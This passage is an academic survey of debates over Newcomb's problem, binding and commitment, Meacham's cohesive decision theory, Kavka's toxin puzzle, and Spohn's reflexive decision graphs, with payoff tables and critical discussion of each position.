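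Viger and colleagues reject the division into stages. They compare the examination and the later choice to a golf swing and its follow-through. A golfer with a sore shoulder might plan to stop swinging once she has hit the ball, since nothing she does after that can affect its flight, but planning to stop will make her hit it badly. In the same way, they argue, a person's examination and her later choice form one unit that her rationality holds together. The comparison may help Burgess more than it hurts him, because the golfer's intention to follow through improves the shot and the follow-through itself adds nothing. If a friend caught her club just after impact, the ball would land in the same place.

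### Two offers

Commitments also show a difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal decision theorist two commitments, a thought experiment they credit to Yudkowsky's 2010 work. She eagerly accepts a commitment to one-box that takes effect before the prediction, but refuses a commitment not to smoke that takes effect before the cancer spreads. They cite Burgess for this response.

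The commitment not to smoke would cost her the $1,000 that smoking is worth and would not change her probability of cancer, however early it took effect.

Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the two problems differ in a way that matters to the decision. A causal decision theorist can agree that they differ before the prediction, but if both offers arrive after it, she will refuse both for the same reason. The thought experiment therefore explains how someone could consistently commit to one box and go on smoking, but a person who made no commitment before the prediction still needs a reason to leave the $1,000.

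### Binding

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argued in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that even a perfectly rational person may badly need "binding", their word for the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a later course of action. In their example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another, faster and faster, so that the offers end within a finite time. Eve likes apple, but she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces. If none of her choices influences her later ones, she can reason at each offer that one more piece will not turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she may as well take it. She therefore takes every piece and is expelled.

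Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigned values in the case. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, and losing Eden has a value of −10. Eve takes every piece and ends up at −9, although refusing them all would have left her at 0. Announcing at the start that she will stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because when the next piece arrives she will still do better by taking it. If she can bind herself, she can take a million pieces and stay in the Garden.

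Arntzenius and his co-authors were causal decision theorists who stood by the conclusion that an Eve who can't bind herself is rationally required to take every piece. To make this easier to accept, they replaced her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Every adviser is right to recommend taking that piece. In their view, Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

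Meacham drew a general principle from this, which they confirmed they held. If a theory gives a bad result only for people who can't bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. He then showed that the principle helps EDT more than they, as causal decision theorists, would have liked. Gibbard and Harper had answered "Why ain'cha rich?" with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Once the chooser can see the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, and its followers usually get $1,000. But an evidential decision theorist who could bind herself to one box before looking would do so, and would usually get the million.

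Arntzenius's second case against EDT involves ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, each of which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. If she is going to win, she prefers to win $2, and if she is going to lose, she prefers to lose $1, so a follower of EDT always bets on the Red Sox. She can expect to lose $7 over the series, while a follower of CDT bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. Again, an evidential decision theorist who could bind herself in advance would do as well as a follower of CDT.

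Binding doesn't help CDT in the same way. If the predictor made its prediction before the chooser was born, no commitment she makes can affect it, so CDT recommends taking both boxes and she gets $1,000. Under the proposed principle, therefore, only CDT still faces the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection.

Meacham rejected the principle. Eve would be fine if she could bind herself, but that is a different situation, and it doesn't excuse bad advice in the one she is in. The excuse would hold if no theory could have helped her, but a theory can, by recommending whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do.

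### Meacham's rule

Meacham called a theory of this kind "cohesive decision theory". It evaluates comprehensive strategies, which specify an act for every combination of beliefs, values and options that a person could have. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy S is:

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

Here w ranges over possible worlds, ic(w : S) is the agent's initial probability for w on the supposition that she follows S, and iu(w) is how much she initially values w. In the evidential version, ic(w : S) is an ordinary conditional probability, while the causal version uses the kind of supposition found in CDT. The agent should find the strategy with the highest total and perform the act it specifies for her present situation. She need not have made a plan, bound herself or foreseen the problem.

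In the standard problem, the evidential version gives the strategies of taking one box and taking both the same values that EDT gives the acts, so it recommends one box. The causal version agrees only if the chooser is already following a strategy when the predictor examines her, as she would be if she had bound herself to it. If the predictor finished before her birth, the causal version recommends both boxes, while the evidential version still recommends one. The evidential version therefore avoids Fisher's difficulty in finding a critical point early enough.

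When the boxes are transparent, a strategy must cover what the agent will do if she sees the million and what she will do if she sees an empty box. An agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million and only one on seeing an empty box would falsify any prediction, so Meacham's version of the story excludes her. An agent who would do the reverse would fulfil any prediction, and Meacham assumes that the predictor saves its money by leaving her box empty.

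| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected result with a 99% predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $1,000 |

The best strategy is to take one box whatever she sees. Usually she sees $1,000,000, takes it, and leaves the $1,000 beside it. One time in a hundred she sees an empty box, and if she follows the strategy, she takes only that box and gets nothing.

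This last piece of advice no longer follows if the story is changed slightly so that the predictor fills the box for anyone who would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. The agent can then take one box when the million is there and both when it isn't. That strategy is worth $990,010, slightly more than always taking one box.

### Whose initial beliefs?

Meacham considered taking "initial beliefs" literally, as the first probabilities a person ever had, but thought it arbitrary to give those so much authority. They probably wouldn't cover predictors either, since most people reach adulthood without an opinion about them. Meacham preferred the probabilities a person ought to have if she had no evidence at all. Another possibility, which he credited to Dennis Whitcomb, was to use the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation.

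Under either proposal, the chooser need not have thought about Newcomb's problem beforehand. Suppose the initial probability of ever facing it is n. If a strategy for the problem makes no difference anywhere else, taking one box adds n × $990,000 to the expected payoff and taking both adds n × $11,000, so taking one box is better for any n above zero. The initial beliefs must also not include what is in the boxes. Meacham noted that if they did, an evidential decision theorist would see nothing to gain by committing herself to taking one box.

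The assumption that the strategy makes no difference elsewhere is open to doubt. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon puts a million in the opaque box only if it finds that the chooser would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes from the demon, but habitual two-boxers will usually find a million there and one-boxers won't. If the demon is also right 99% of the time, two-boxers do better against it by $980,000 on average. Let r be the initial probability of meeting the demon. Meacham's evidential rule then recommends one box in the original problem only if:

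n × $979,000 > r × $980,000

So n has to be slightly larger than r. Schwarz thinks that the two stories are equally far-fetched, and that without more information about the world nobody can say which disposition is more beneficial. A reader commented on the post that people reward others for being trustworthy all the time, while vengeful demons are rare. Under Meacham's rule, an agent's strategy may depend on what she has learned about the world, including how rare demons are. But she can't disregard the demon just because she has met the other predictor today.

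### Deciding, and ignoring what one has learned

Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class used EDT's reasoning. They argued instead that committing to one box would make the million likely, and many agreed that this also supports taking one box when both boxes are transparent. Schwarz grants that an ideally rational person who knew of the game in time would bind herself to taking one box if she could. But when the boxes arrived, she would be carrying out a plan like a machine rather than deciding anything. Schwarz concludes that a rational agent might end up taking one box, but can't rationally decide to. Spohn has recommended that people bind themselves this way even if they don't expect to face the problem, though he also argues that a chooser may have had their mind made up all along.

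This is a good objection to treating binding as a defence of the later choice. It does not apply to Meacham's rule, because the rule's followers are free to take the $1,000 and have to decide not to, so they need a reason that someone who had bound herself would not. Several people asked Meacham why it is reasonable for an agent to follow her initial beliefs when she now has better ones. He answered that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's present beliefs, the question assumes the standard theory, and if it means following the cohesive rule, the agent is already being reasonable. He thought the rule was justified by how well its recommendations fit people's intuitions.

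The transparent boxes are awkward for him by that test. The agent does use what she sees, since her strategy can give different instructions for a full box and an empty one, but she still gives weight to outcomes that she can see have not happened. When she sees an empty box, she gives up $1,000 for the sake of a million that she would have had if the predictor had not made a mistake.

Another of Meacham's examples concerns an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. Under the standard theory, she should stay at home. Going and not drinking is a better strategy than staying at home, so she should go according to the cohesive rule. The rule evaluates each strategy as though she were certain to follow it, even when she has good evidence that she won't.

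Even the evidential version of the rule permits smoking in the smoking lesion case if the lesion works only by making people want to smoke. A strategy specifies what a person should do given her desires, so following a strategy of smoking when she wants to is no evidence that she has the lesion. The evidential version still recommends one-boxing, because the predictor responds to the strategy. The tickle defence also permits smoking, but it does not recommend one-boxing. If the lesion also influences which strategies people follow, however, the evidential version may recommend abstaining.

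### Meacham's assessment

Meacham offered his rule mainly as proof that a theory could help people who can't bind themselves, and did not claim to have found the correct theory. He thought the failures of EDT and CDT made the rule more attractive, but that some form of standard theory might still be the most plausible overall. One counterintuitive consequence he listed for the evidential version was its advice to take one box when both are transparent.

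He also sketched a version that would coordinate different people by choosing a strategy for every possible agent at once. This would help with Hi-Lo, where both players want the same outcome, but it would not get Ann and Ben to leave the money in their prisoner's dilemma if each cares only about being rich. The best combined strategy by Ann's values has Ben leave his $1,000 while she takes hers, and the best by Ben's values is the reverse. Each would therefore follow their own part of the strategy they prefer and take the money.

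### Greene on starting from success

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, groups Meacham's proposal with Gauthier's and defends the general approach. Greene thinks decision theorists should test theories much as a pharmacist tests a drug, but with thought experiments. The experimenter varies one thing, holds fixed whatever it does not influence, and sees how people fare. If she varies the act in Newcomb's problem, the prediction stays fixed and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. If she instead varies the decision theory that people use, the predictor responds to the difference, and people whose theory recommends one box usually get the million. Greene holds that both results are causal and that neither changes if the boxes are transparent. On this account, one-boxers and two-boxers could agree about expected utility and disagree only about what to vary.

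Greene takes the idea of judging rules by their results from the economist Thomas Schelling. In one game, two people in separate rooms win a prize if they name the same side of a coin. In game theory, heads and tails are equally good choices, and players who pick at random match half the time. Most people say "heads", so they match much more often. Schelling thought the rule that works best in such a game is rational, whatever its justification.

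A common worry about this method is that rational choice depends on what a person believes, while an experiment measures what happens. Someone with false beliefs may choose sensibly and do badly. Greene answers that we should describe the person's beliefs in full, imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, and run the experiment there.

That seems to deal with the worry about false beliefs, but varying the chooser's theory rather than her act is harder to defend. Someone standing in front of the boxes can still take one or two, but she can no longer change the theory she held when the predictor examined her. A two-boxer can accept Greene's second experiment as good evidence about what to teach people before they meet a predictor, which is Burgess's advice for the first stage. Drescher's objection to Fisher's theory also applies to the experiment. If the prediction was made before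 the chooser's birth, assigning her a new theory would not change it, and people with a two-boxing theory would come out $1,000 ahead.

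## 2003 to 2012: Spohn's reflexive decision graphs

Burgess thought that a chooser should commit herself to one box before the prediction and take both if she has missed that chance. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that she may not have missed it, because she can decide long before she acts. If the predictor responded to that decision, he argued, a causal decision theorist should take one box.

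Spohn had been a two-boxer since 1976, when he worked out his own version of CDT in his doctoral thesis. For over twenty years he accepted Lewis's reply to "Why ain'cha rich?", that two-boxers never had a chance of the million, but he eventually came to find it "self-pitying". In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), he objected that rationality should show in how well people adapt to the conditions of success.

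A repeated version of the problem added to Spohn's doubts. Suppose someone plays once a day for exactly a hundred days. If all goes well, a steady one-boxer collects $100 million. But if taking both boxes is the only rational choice in a single game, a rational player will take both on the last day, and a predictor who understands her will foresee this. Her choice on the 99th day then can't improve the outcome on the last, so she will take both on that day too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. She ends up with $100,000. Spohn thought this absurd. He found the backward reasoning too forceful to dismiss, so he blamed the claim that taking both boxes is the only rational choice in a single game.

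Spohn still wanted to be a causal decision theorist, which for him meant keeping two rules. When deciding, a person should ignore her estimate of how likely she is to perform an act, and she should treat anything the act does not influence as probabilistically independent of it. He had defended the first rule in 1977 with an argument about betting, which a commenter quotes under the LessWrong post *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*. Someone's willingness to bet on an event usually shows how probable she thinks it is, because she accepts only if the odds are good enough. But if the event is her own act, she can accept any bet with a large enough prize and then perform the act, however unlikely she had thought it. Under these rules, a case for one-boxing has to rest on causal relations, not merely on one-boxing being good news.

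### What a decision causes besides the act

In the graph of Eells's argument, the decision node (the chooser's state of mind) leads only to the action node (what she does). Spohn added that a decision can have effects that don't pass through the action. Someone who has decided to leave her job may look so relieved at dinner that her husband guesses before she has resigned. Her decision causes the relief, and would have done so even if her employer had closed the next morning before she could resign. People constantly read one another's intentions from faces and gestures, and Spohn finds it "somehow eerie" when someone is so controlled that only their actions reveal their intentions. He says that his whole argument depends on such side effects being possible.

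A decision may also come long before the act. People choose a holiday months ahead, or go to bed with a plan and carry it out in the morning. For Spohn, being decided on an act means being in a state in which that act is best by one's own beliefs and desires, and deciding doesn't have to be a mental event that happens at a particular time.

Spohn calls a causal graph that includes the agent's own decisions a reflexive decision graph, because in drawing it the agent reflects on what causes her acts. Most authors use "decision node" for the act itself, and he thinks this has hidden the difference between decision and act from the start.

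### The toxin puzzle

Spohn found his argument more convincing in the toxin puzzle, which Burgess had compared to Newcomb's problem. In the original version, from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention. If she has it, the money reaches her account by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink, and she is then free to change her mind.

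She first thinks of intending to drink and then changing her mind after midnight, but someone with that plan does not intend to drink. Her son suggests hiring a hitman to kill her if she leaves the toxin untouched. That would work, but the contract forbids hypnosis and outside incentives. Kavka concluded that she would find it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to form the intention. Intentions rest on reasons for the intended act, and she has no reason to drink once the money has or hasn't arrived. She has a million reasons to intend to drink, but she can't intend at will, just as she can't believe something because someone will pay her to.

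Spohn reduces the prize to $10,000 and the illness to a few hours. Suppose the agent would pay $500 to avoid the illness. Her situation then has two possible graphs. In both, the scanner's reading causes the reward, and drinking causes the illness.

In one graph she decides at noon, with the glass in front of her, and the only arrow from her decision leads to drinking. The scanner has already produced its result, so drinking would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, and she should not drink the toxin.

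In the other, she decides before midnight. Her decision has two arrows, one to the scanner's reading and one to drinking the next day. If she decides to drink, she gets $10,000 and an illness that costs her $500, which leaves her $9,500 ahead. If she decides not to, she gets nothing. She should therefore decide to drink, and she should drink at noon. Every arrow runs forwards in time, and the calculation is an ordinary causal one. Spohn adds that she can choose when to decide, and deciding before midnight is worth $9,500 more to her than waiting until noon.

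Kavka could accept all this arithmetic, because his puzzle is whether someone who foresees her situation at noon can form the intention, not whether the intention is worth having. Spohn answers that being decided includes refusing to reopen the question. If she leaves herself any room to reconsider, or even hopes that she will be unable to swallow the toxin, she has not decided and the scanner should detect no intention. She can't foresee a second decision at noon and still regard tonight's as a decision. She may weaken the next day, but the graph represents how she sees her situation when she makes up her mind.

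A commenter on the LessWrong post complains that Spohn assumes without argument that such commitment is possible. Another replies that people manage it all the time, and describes resting on a 100-mile outing until the determination to finish could overcome the fatigue. But that person presumably still wanted to have covered 100 miles, whereas at noon nothing the drinker wants depends on drinking. The same commenter suspects that the story is inconsistent, because the scanner can detect the intention at midnight only if she can settle the matter by then. But the scanner only has to detect a state she is in at midnight. If Kavka is right, it will correctly report that hardly anyone has the intention.

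The early graph shows which decision would be best if she can make it and keep to it, but her ability to do so is a separate assumption. Spohn thinks this assumption is modest in Newcomb's problem, because leaving $1,000 on a table takes very little resolve. By contrast, drinking a disgusting toxin takes some courage, and Ulysses would have needed superhuman resolve to withstand the Sirens, so he was wise to have himself tied to the mast.

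### Four graphs of Newcomb's problem

Spohn draws four graphs of Newcomb's problem, two with a decision node and two without. In all four, the act and the prediction together determine how much money the chooser receives.

| Graph | What connects the act and the prediction | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain graph | Nothing | Take both boxes |
| Graph with a backward arrow | Act → prediction | Take one box |
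| Eells's graph | Hidden factor → prediction; hidden factor → decision → act | Take both boxes |
| Spohn's graph | Decision → prediction; decision → act | Take one box |

Causal theorists usually use the plain graph, which leaves the predictor's record out of the calculation. Viger and colleagues describe someone for whom this graph is clearly right. A contestant falls ill just before the show, and a friend whom the predictor never examined plays in her place. The friend should take both boxes and hope the contestant was a firm one-boxer.

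Nobody doubts that one-boxing would be right if the act caused the prediction, but the prediction comes first, and Spohn rejects backward causation as absurd. He still defends the graph with the backward arrow, which he interprets as a "shadow arrow", the trace that remains when someone leaves a common cause out of the graph.

The graphs with a decision node differ over what that common cause is. Eells took it to be an unknown factor behind the decision, and his screening-off argument then favours taking both boxes. Spohn asks why the cause has to be so obscure, and proposes what he calls a "shamefully simple" alternative, that the decision itself is the common cause. If the predictor responds to the decision with 99% accuracy, deciding to take one box is worth $990,000 and deciding to take both is worth $11,000. EDT assigns the same values to the acts, but here they measure what each decision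 causes.

The chooser in Spohn's graph could still compare acts rather than decisions. Whatever she has decided, taking both boxes would bring her $1,000 more than taking one. Spohn accepts that the best decision and the best act can differ in this way, and holds that when they do, it is rational to choose the best decision and carry it out. A two-boxer might agree with every arrow he draws and reject only this claim.

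Whether the graph fits Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. Spohn thinks the chooser should rule out luck because the predictor's record is so long. This also rules out a predictor who goes by the shape of people's noses, since that predictor would need luck to be right. The prediction can't have caused her decision, because she has no information about it. The remaining possibility is that the predictor understands how she decides. She believes that she acts rationally and can hardly think that anyone has a better theory of her, so she may suppose that the predictor uses the same theory. A predictor is also more likely to observe the effects of her rationality than its causes.

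This is reasonable if the predictor interviews people, since what they say and how they look are partly effects of what they have already decided. It is less convincing if the predictor studies their genes or childhoods, and the chooser cannot tell from a 99% accuracy record which kind of predictor she faces. In 2003 Spohn therefore claimed only that she may see her situation his way. He could not say that she should, because Eells's graph might be the right one, or the predictor might expect her to give in to temptation at the last moment. By 2012 he was claiming, in the title of an article, that causal decision theorists should take one box.

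### Three smoking stories

Spohn's conclusion looks like EDT's, and he uses three stories about smoking to show where he differs. In all three, smokers get lung cancer more often than nonsmokers.

In the true story, smoking causes cancer, so people should not smoke. The second story is the smoking lesion with a gene in place of the lesion. It has the structure of Eells's graph, and Spohn says that someone with the desire to smoke should smoke. In the third story, the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking. This story has the structure of Spohn's own graph, and he says that someone who knows the facts should not smoke or even want to.

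For Spohn, then, a correlation between an act and an outcome matters if the act or the decision to perform it causes the outcome, but not if something earlier than the decision causes both. On these rules, as on Fisher's, a chooser can take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the story with the gene, but she should take both boxes if the predictor merely tested her genes.

The advice in the third story is harder to accept than Spohn suggests, because he treats wanting to smoke and deciding to smoke as a single state. Suppose the desire costs a person $980,000 in expectation, as the lesion did. A pill that prevented the desire would be well worth taking. But someone who already has the desire can't lower her risk by not smoking, and she would lose $1,000 worth of pleasure. Spohn says that a rational person would not have the desire in the first place, but reasoning seldom removes a craving.

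His position is stronger if the decision to smoke itself does the damage. If resolving to smoke released a hormone that harmed the lungs, whether or not the person ever lit a cigarette, she would have a plain causal reason not to resolve to smoke. Once she had resolved and the hormone had harmed her lungs, however, she might as well smoke. The causal reason applies only while the decision is still open, and in Newcomb's problem the decision would have to have been open before the predictor made its prediction.

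### Committed all along

The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for a decision by midnight, but the chooser in Newcomb's problem may not hear of the boxes until she is standing in front of them. If she decides then, her decision comes after the prediction and can't have caused it, so Spohn's graph does not apply.

Spohn regards this as the misleading part of the story. Even if the chooser begins to deliberate only when she sees the boxes, he says, she may have been committed to one box all along, and her deliberation may only reveal this to her. He admits that it sounds strange to be committed on a matter one has never thought about, and that this may be the weak part of his account, but he insists that it is the only weak part.

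To make the commitment seem less strange, Spohn compares it to a belief. Most people have believed for years that no polar bears live in the African wild, although they have probably never asked themselves the question. He thinks decisions are often like this, and that people who stop to reflect frequently find they had already made up their minds.

People do sometimes discover that they had already made a decision, for instance when someone spends a week weighing two flats and realises that she had chosen one on the first visit. But the polar bears are an easy case, because the answer follows at once from what people already believe about where polar bears live. Someone who has never multiplied 17 by 23 can work out that the answer is 391, but it would be odd to claim that she had believed it all her life. For a person who has never considered a problem like Newcomb's, the choice between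 one box and two seems closer to the sum. Many people hesitate over it for a long time, and Spohn himself changed his answer after more than two decades.

In an imaginary dialogue in his 2003 article, Spohn has an opponent ask how anyone could have decided without reflecting first. He replies that the predictor relies on having seen the chooser behave rationally on many other occasions, not on having watched her ponder the boxes. It infers that she will be rational here too, and since rationality requires a commitment to one box in this kind of situation, it fills the box. On this view, her decision could date from when she became rational. Spohn says that he still feels the pull of the opponent's side very strongly.

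However, her behaviour on other occasions would give the predictor very little evidence about what she will choose. CDT and EDT recommend the same act in nearly every decision people face, so a record of sensible choices is equally good evidence of a future one-boxer and a future two-boxer. To infer from her rationality that she will take one box, the predictor must assume that one-boxing is rational, which is what Spohn is trying to establish. A predictor who agreed with Lewis that two-boxing is rational would use the same record to predict that she will take both boxes, and would leave the opaque box empty.

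Spohn can answer that his argument starts from the early decision, not from that premise. Once that decision is in the graph, an ordinary causal calculation favours one box. But a newcomer to the problem has to be able to use this calculation. If she was committed all along, she can only find out which commitment she has, and it is too late to choose the better one. If she can still choose, her decision is a new one and the prediction does not depend on it. Spohn gives no weight to purely evidential reasons, so she also can't argue for one box on the grounds that reaching that conclusion would show she had been a one-boxer from the start.

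The account works less well for someone who grew up as a two-boxer. Suppose her parents were causal decision theorists and she has agreed with them since childhood. A predictor examines her when she is twenty. At thirty she reads Spohn's article, finds it persuasive, and is then shown the two boxes. Her long-standing decision was to take both, so if the predictor went by that decision, the opaque box is almost certainly empty. She will take both boxes unless she makes a new decision. But a new decision would come too late to have influenced the prediction, and as with a decision about the toxin at noon, a causal calculation would favour the extra money. Spohn can say that she was less than fully rational at twenty, but he can't give her a reason to leave the $1,000 now.

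If an accurate predictor foresaw that she would change her mind, it must have relied on something other than the decision she had made by the age of twenty. This other factor, perhaps an openness to argument, led both to the prediction and to her later conversion, as in Eells's graph, where a hidden factor lies behind the decision. The same applies to Spohn himself. He was a convinced two-boxer in 1990, so a predictor who examined him then could have filled a box for him to open in 2012 only by using something other than his decision at the time to foresee his conversion.

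Viger and colleagues offer Spohn what they call a friendly amendment. They treat the examination and the later choice as one process whose first stage is the common cause, and the chooser may change her mind several times before the process ends. This removes the need for a fully formed commitment that she has never noticed. But the first stage of the convert's decision to take one box would then be a settled intention to take both. It seems more natural to call her state at twenty a cause of her later decision than the beginning of it. Viger and colleagues also apply their account to predictions made in the remote past, where they allow that only the very end of the causal chain consists of the chooser's own mental states. The common cause then lies outside anything she could call her decision, and it plays the same role in the graph as Eells's hidden factor.

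## How Spohn's two graphs are connected, and the objections to them

Spohn drew two graphs of Newcomb's problem, one with a node for the chooser's decision and one without. In the fuller graph, the decision causes both the prediction and the act. In the simpler one, an arrow runs from the act back to the earlier prediction. Spohn needed the simpler graph because he wanted the ordinary causal rule, which ranks acts, to recommend one box. He therefore had to show that removing the decision node from the fuller graph produces the backward arrow, and that he hadn't added it just to get the answer he wanted.

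### Leaving a variable out

Spohn starts from the causal Markov condition, which Glymour and Meek also used. Under this condition, a variable's direct causes screen it off from everything it doesn't influence. In an example Spohn borrows from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Someone who already knows the pavement is wet learns nothing more about how slippery it is by learning the season. Spohn also requires that the graph have no arrows beyond those needed to meet the Markov condition.

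Now suppose we delete a node but keep the probabilities of everything else as they were. The arrows that didn't touch the deleted node stay, and new ones appear in two main cases:

- If the deleted node was in the middle of a chain, an arrow now bridges the gap. Without the wet pavement, arrows run straight from the rain and the sprinkler to the slipperiness.
- If the deleted node was a common cause, an arrow now joins its effects, running from the earlier to the later. Without the season, an arrow runs from the rain to the sprinkler, because they are correlated and nothing left in the graph explains why.

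(New arrows also appear in a rarer case that doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem.)

An arrow in a small graph may stand for direct influence, for a chain of causes or for a common cause outside the graph. Rain doesn't switch sprinklers on, for example, so an arrow between them may mean only that they have a common cause. Since every graph we draw leaves something out, Spohn thinks we should always allow for all three readings. He proved that two variables without an arrow between them in the small graph have none in the larger graph either, unless a causal connection happens not to show up in the probabilities.

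### Cutting the arrows into acts

So far the graph describes an onlooker's view. For the view of someone who is about to act, Spohn adds two principles, which he treats as the core of CDT:

1. The model contains no probabilities for the acts she is deciding about.
2. Those acts have no causes in the model.

The second principle follows from the first, because an arrow into an act would require a probability for the act given its cause. We turn an onlooker's graph into an agent's by cutting every arrow that leads into an act. Spohn, like Pearl, calls this truncation, and it has the same result as intervening on the act. The act is then probabilistically independent of everything it doesn't influence, so the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

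Spohn came to see, however, that people do predict their own acts. Someone can be quite sure, for example, that she will brush her teeth tonight. People also plan to let their acts depend on what they find out, though only within limits. Someone who has lost her glasses would do best to look wherever she left them, but she can't follow this plan because she doesn't know where that is. Such predictions and plans work through the state of mind in which the person will decide. Spohn therefore added that state to the graph as the decision node and made it the act's only direct cause.

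The fuller model violates both principles because it assigns probabilities to acts and has an arrow into each act. Spohn restores the principles by deleting the chooser's present decision node and then truncating the graph.

### The reversed arrow

If we do this to Spohn's own graph of Newcomb's problem with the rules given so far, two-boxing wins:

1. The decision causes the prediction and, later, the act.
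2. Deleting the decision leaves an arrow from the prediction to the act, because the prediction came first.
3. Truncation cuts this arrow, because it leads into an act.
4. Nothing now connects the act with the prediction, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

Spohn changes step 2 by stipulating that when the decision is removed from the graph, the new arrows always run from the act to the decision's other effects, even if those effects came before the act. Truncation then keeps the arrow from the act to the prediction, because that arrow leads out of the act.

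Suppose the chooser does whatever she decides and the prediction matches her decision 99% of the time. The table compares the results, where q is her probability that the opaque box is full.

| Graph and rule | Probability of a full box | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spohn's graph, arrow reversed | 0.99 if one box, 0.01 if both | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Spohn's graph, arrow in order of time | q in either case | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
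| Eells's graph | q in either case | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

Eells's graph gives the same answer under either rule. In that graph the decision affects only the act, so deleting the decision leaves an arrow from the hidden factor to the act, and truncation cuts that arrow. The hidden factor still influences the prediction, but supposing a different act no longer changes the probability of a full box. The case for one-boxing therefore depends on both Spohn's graph and his stipulation.

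Spohn denies that the reversed arrow represents backward causation. He has shown that an arrow in a reduced graph may represent a common cause, and this one must, because every arrow in the fuller graph runs forwards in time.

Spohn also thinks it shouldn't matter whether the prediction comes before or after the act. Suppose the chooser decides at eight o'clock and takes her box or boxes at eleven, and the host pays her in the evening. A predictor reads her decision from her face at nine. If it writes down its prediction at ten, the ordinary rule produces an arrow into the act, truncation removes it, and she should take both boxes. If it waits until noon, the arrow leads out of the act and survives, and she should take one. Spohn sees no reason to treat the cases differently, since in both the predictor responds to her decision and isn't influenced by her act. He argues that the arrow has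 to lead out of the act in both cases for the graph to preserve the information about the common cause.

He is right that the ordinary rule gives arbitrary advice here, but reversing the arrow isn't the only way to fix it. We could truncate first and delete the decision afterwards. Truncation separates the act from the decision, and so from the prediction. When we then delete the decision, no arrow appears between act and prediction, and the chooser should take both boxes whether the predictor writes at ten or at noon. A two-boxer can therefore agree that timing is irrelevant. She will say that an agent ought to ignore a correlation due to a common cause.

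The choice between the two procedures depends on Spohn's view that it is rational to go by the best decision even when it differs from the best act. In 2003 Spohn held that only his way of removing the decision node carries this view over to the simpler graph. The reversed arrow therefore reflects his view about what to evaluate but gives no independent support for it.

The rules for deleting nodes also make it harder to tell Spohn's graph from Eells's. Suppose a hidden factor causes both the decision and the prediction, and the decision comes first. If the chooser leaves the hidden factor out, the rule for common causes puts an arrow from the decision to the prediction, which gives Spohn's graph. She should then take one box, although she should take both if she keeps the hidden factor in. Similarly, if a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, leaving out the gene makes it look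 as though the desire causes the cancer, and in that story Spohn advises people not to smoke.

Spohn can reply that someone who knows about a hidden factor should include it. But the chooser in Newcomb's problem doesn't know how the predictor works, and by Spohn's own theorem an arrow from her decision to the prediction might always hide an earlier cause.

### The probability of an act she has rejected

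Spohn takes from Eells the condition that a decision-maker knows her own state of mind. If she has decided on one box, that decision has probability 1 in the fuller model, and taking both boxes has probability 0. The $11,000 in the table depends on the probability of a full box given that she takes both, which is then zero divided by zero and therefore undefined.

Her self-knowledge also revives Eells's argument for two-boxing. If she is certain that she has decided on one box, she can be 99% confident that the box is full whichever act she imagines. Her expected payoff would then be $990,000 from taking one box and $991,000 from taking both.

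Spohn avoids this by removing her self-knowledge, and everything that follows from it, along with the decision node. He keeps the probability of each prediction given each decision. These probabilities describe how the predictor responds, and they needn't change when she makes up her mind. In a footnote to his 2003 article, Spohn acknowledged the undefined probability and said one could handle it with the methods he used for games, such as giving every act a small positive probability and letting it shrink.

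Let ε be a small probability that she has decided on both boxes. Then:

P(empty box, given that she takes both) = (0.99 × ε) / ε = 0.99

The answer is the same however small ε becomes, so taking both is worth $11,000, as Spohn needs. But this assumes that if she took both boxes, it would be because she had decided to. She might instead have decided on one box and then grabbed the other on impulse. The predictor responds to her decision, so the opaque box would be full in 99% of these cases. If s is the share of such slips among the cases in which she takes both, then:

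Value of taking both = $11,000 + $980,000 × s

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff unless s is above about 99.9%. When s is 100%, so that all the imagined cases are slips, two-boxing wins by $1,000. Letting the probability of two-boxing shrink to zero doesn't tell us which value of s to use. Spohn sets s to zero by requiring that an agent never do what is irrational in her current state of mind. But the two-boxer's argument is about someone who has decided on one box and asks whether she might still take the other, and Spohn's requirement excludes that case.

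### Dependency equilibria

Spohn's main aim in 2003 was to show that cooperation can be rational in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by switching alone. They treat the players' choices as independent, and in a prisoner's dilemma the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Spohn proposed dependency equilibria, in which the choices may be correlated. Each player calculates her expected payoff given each of her own acts, and gives positive probability only to acts for which it is highest.

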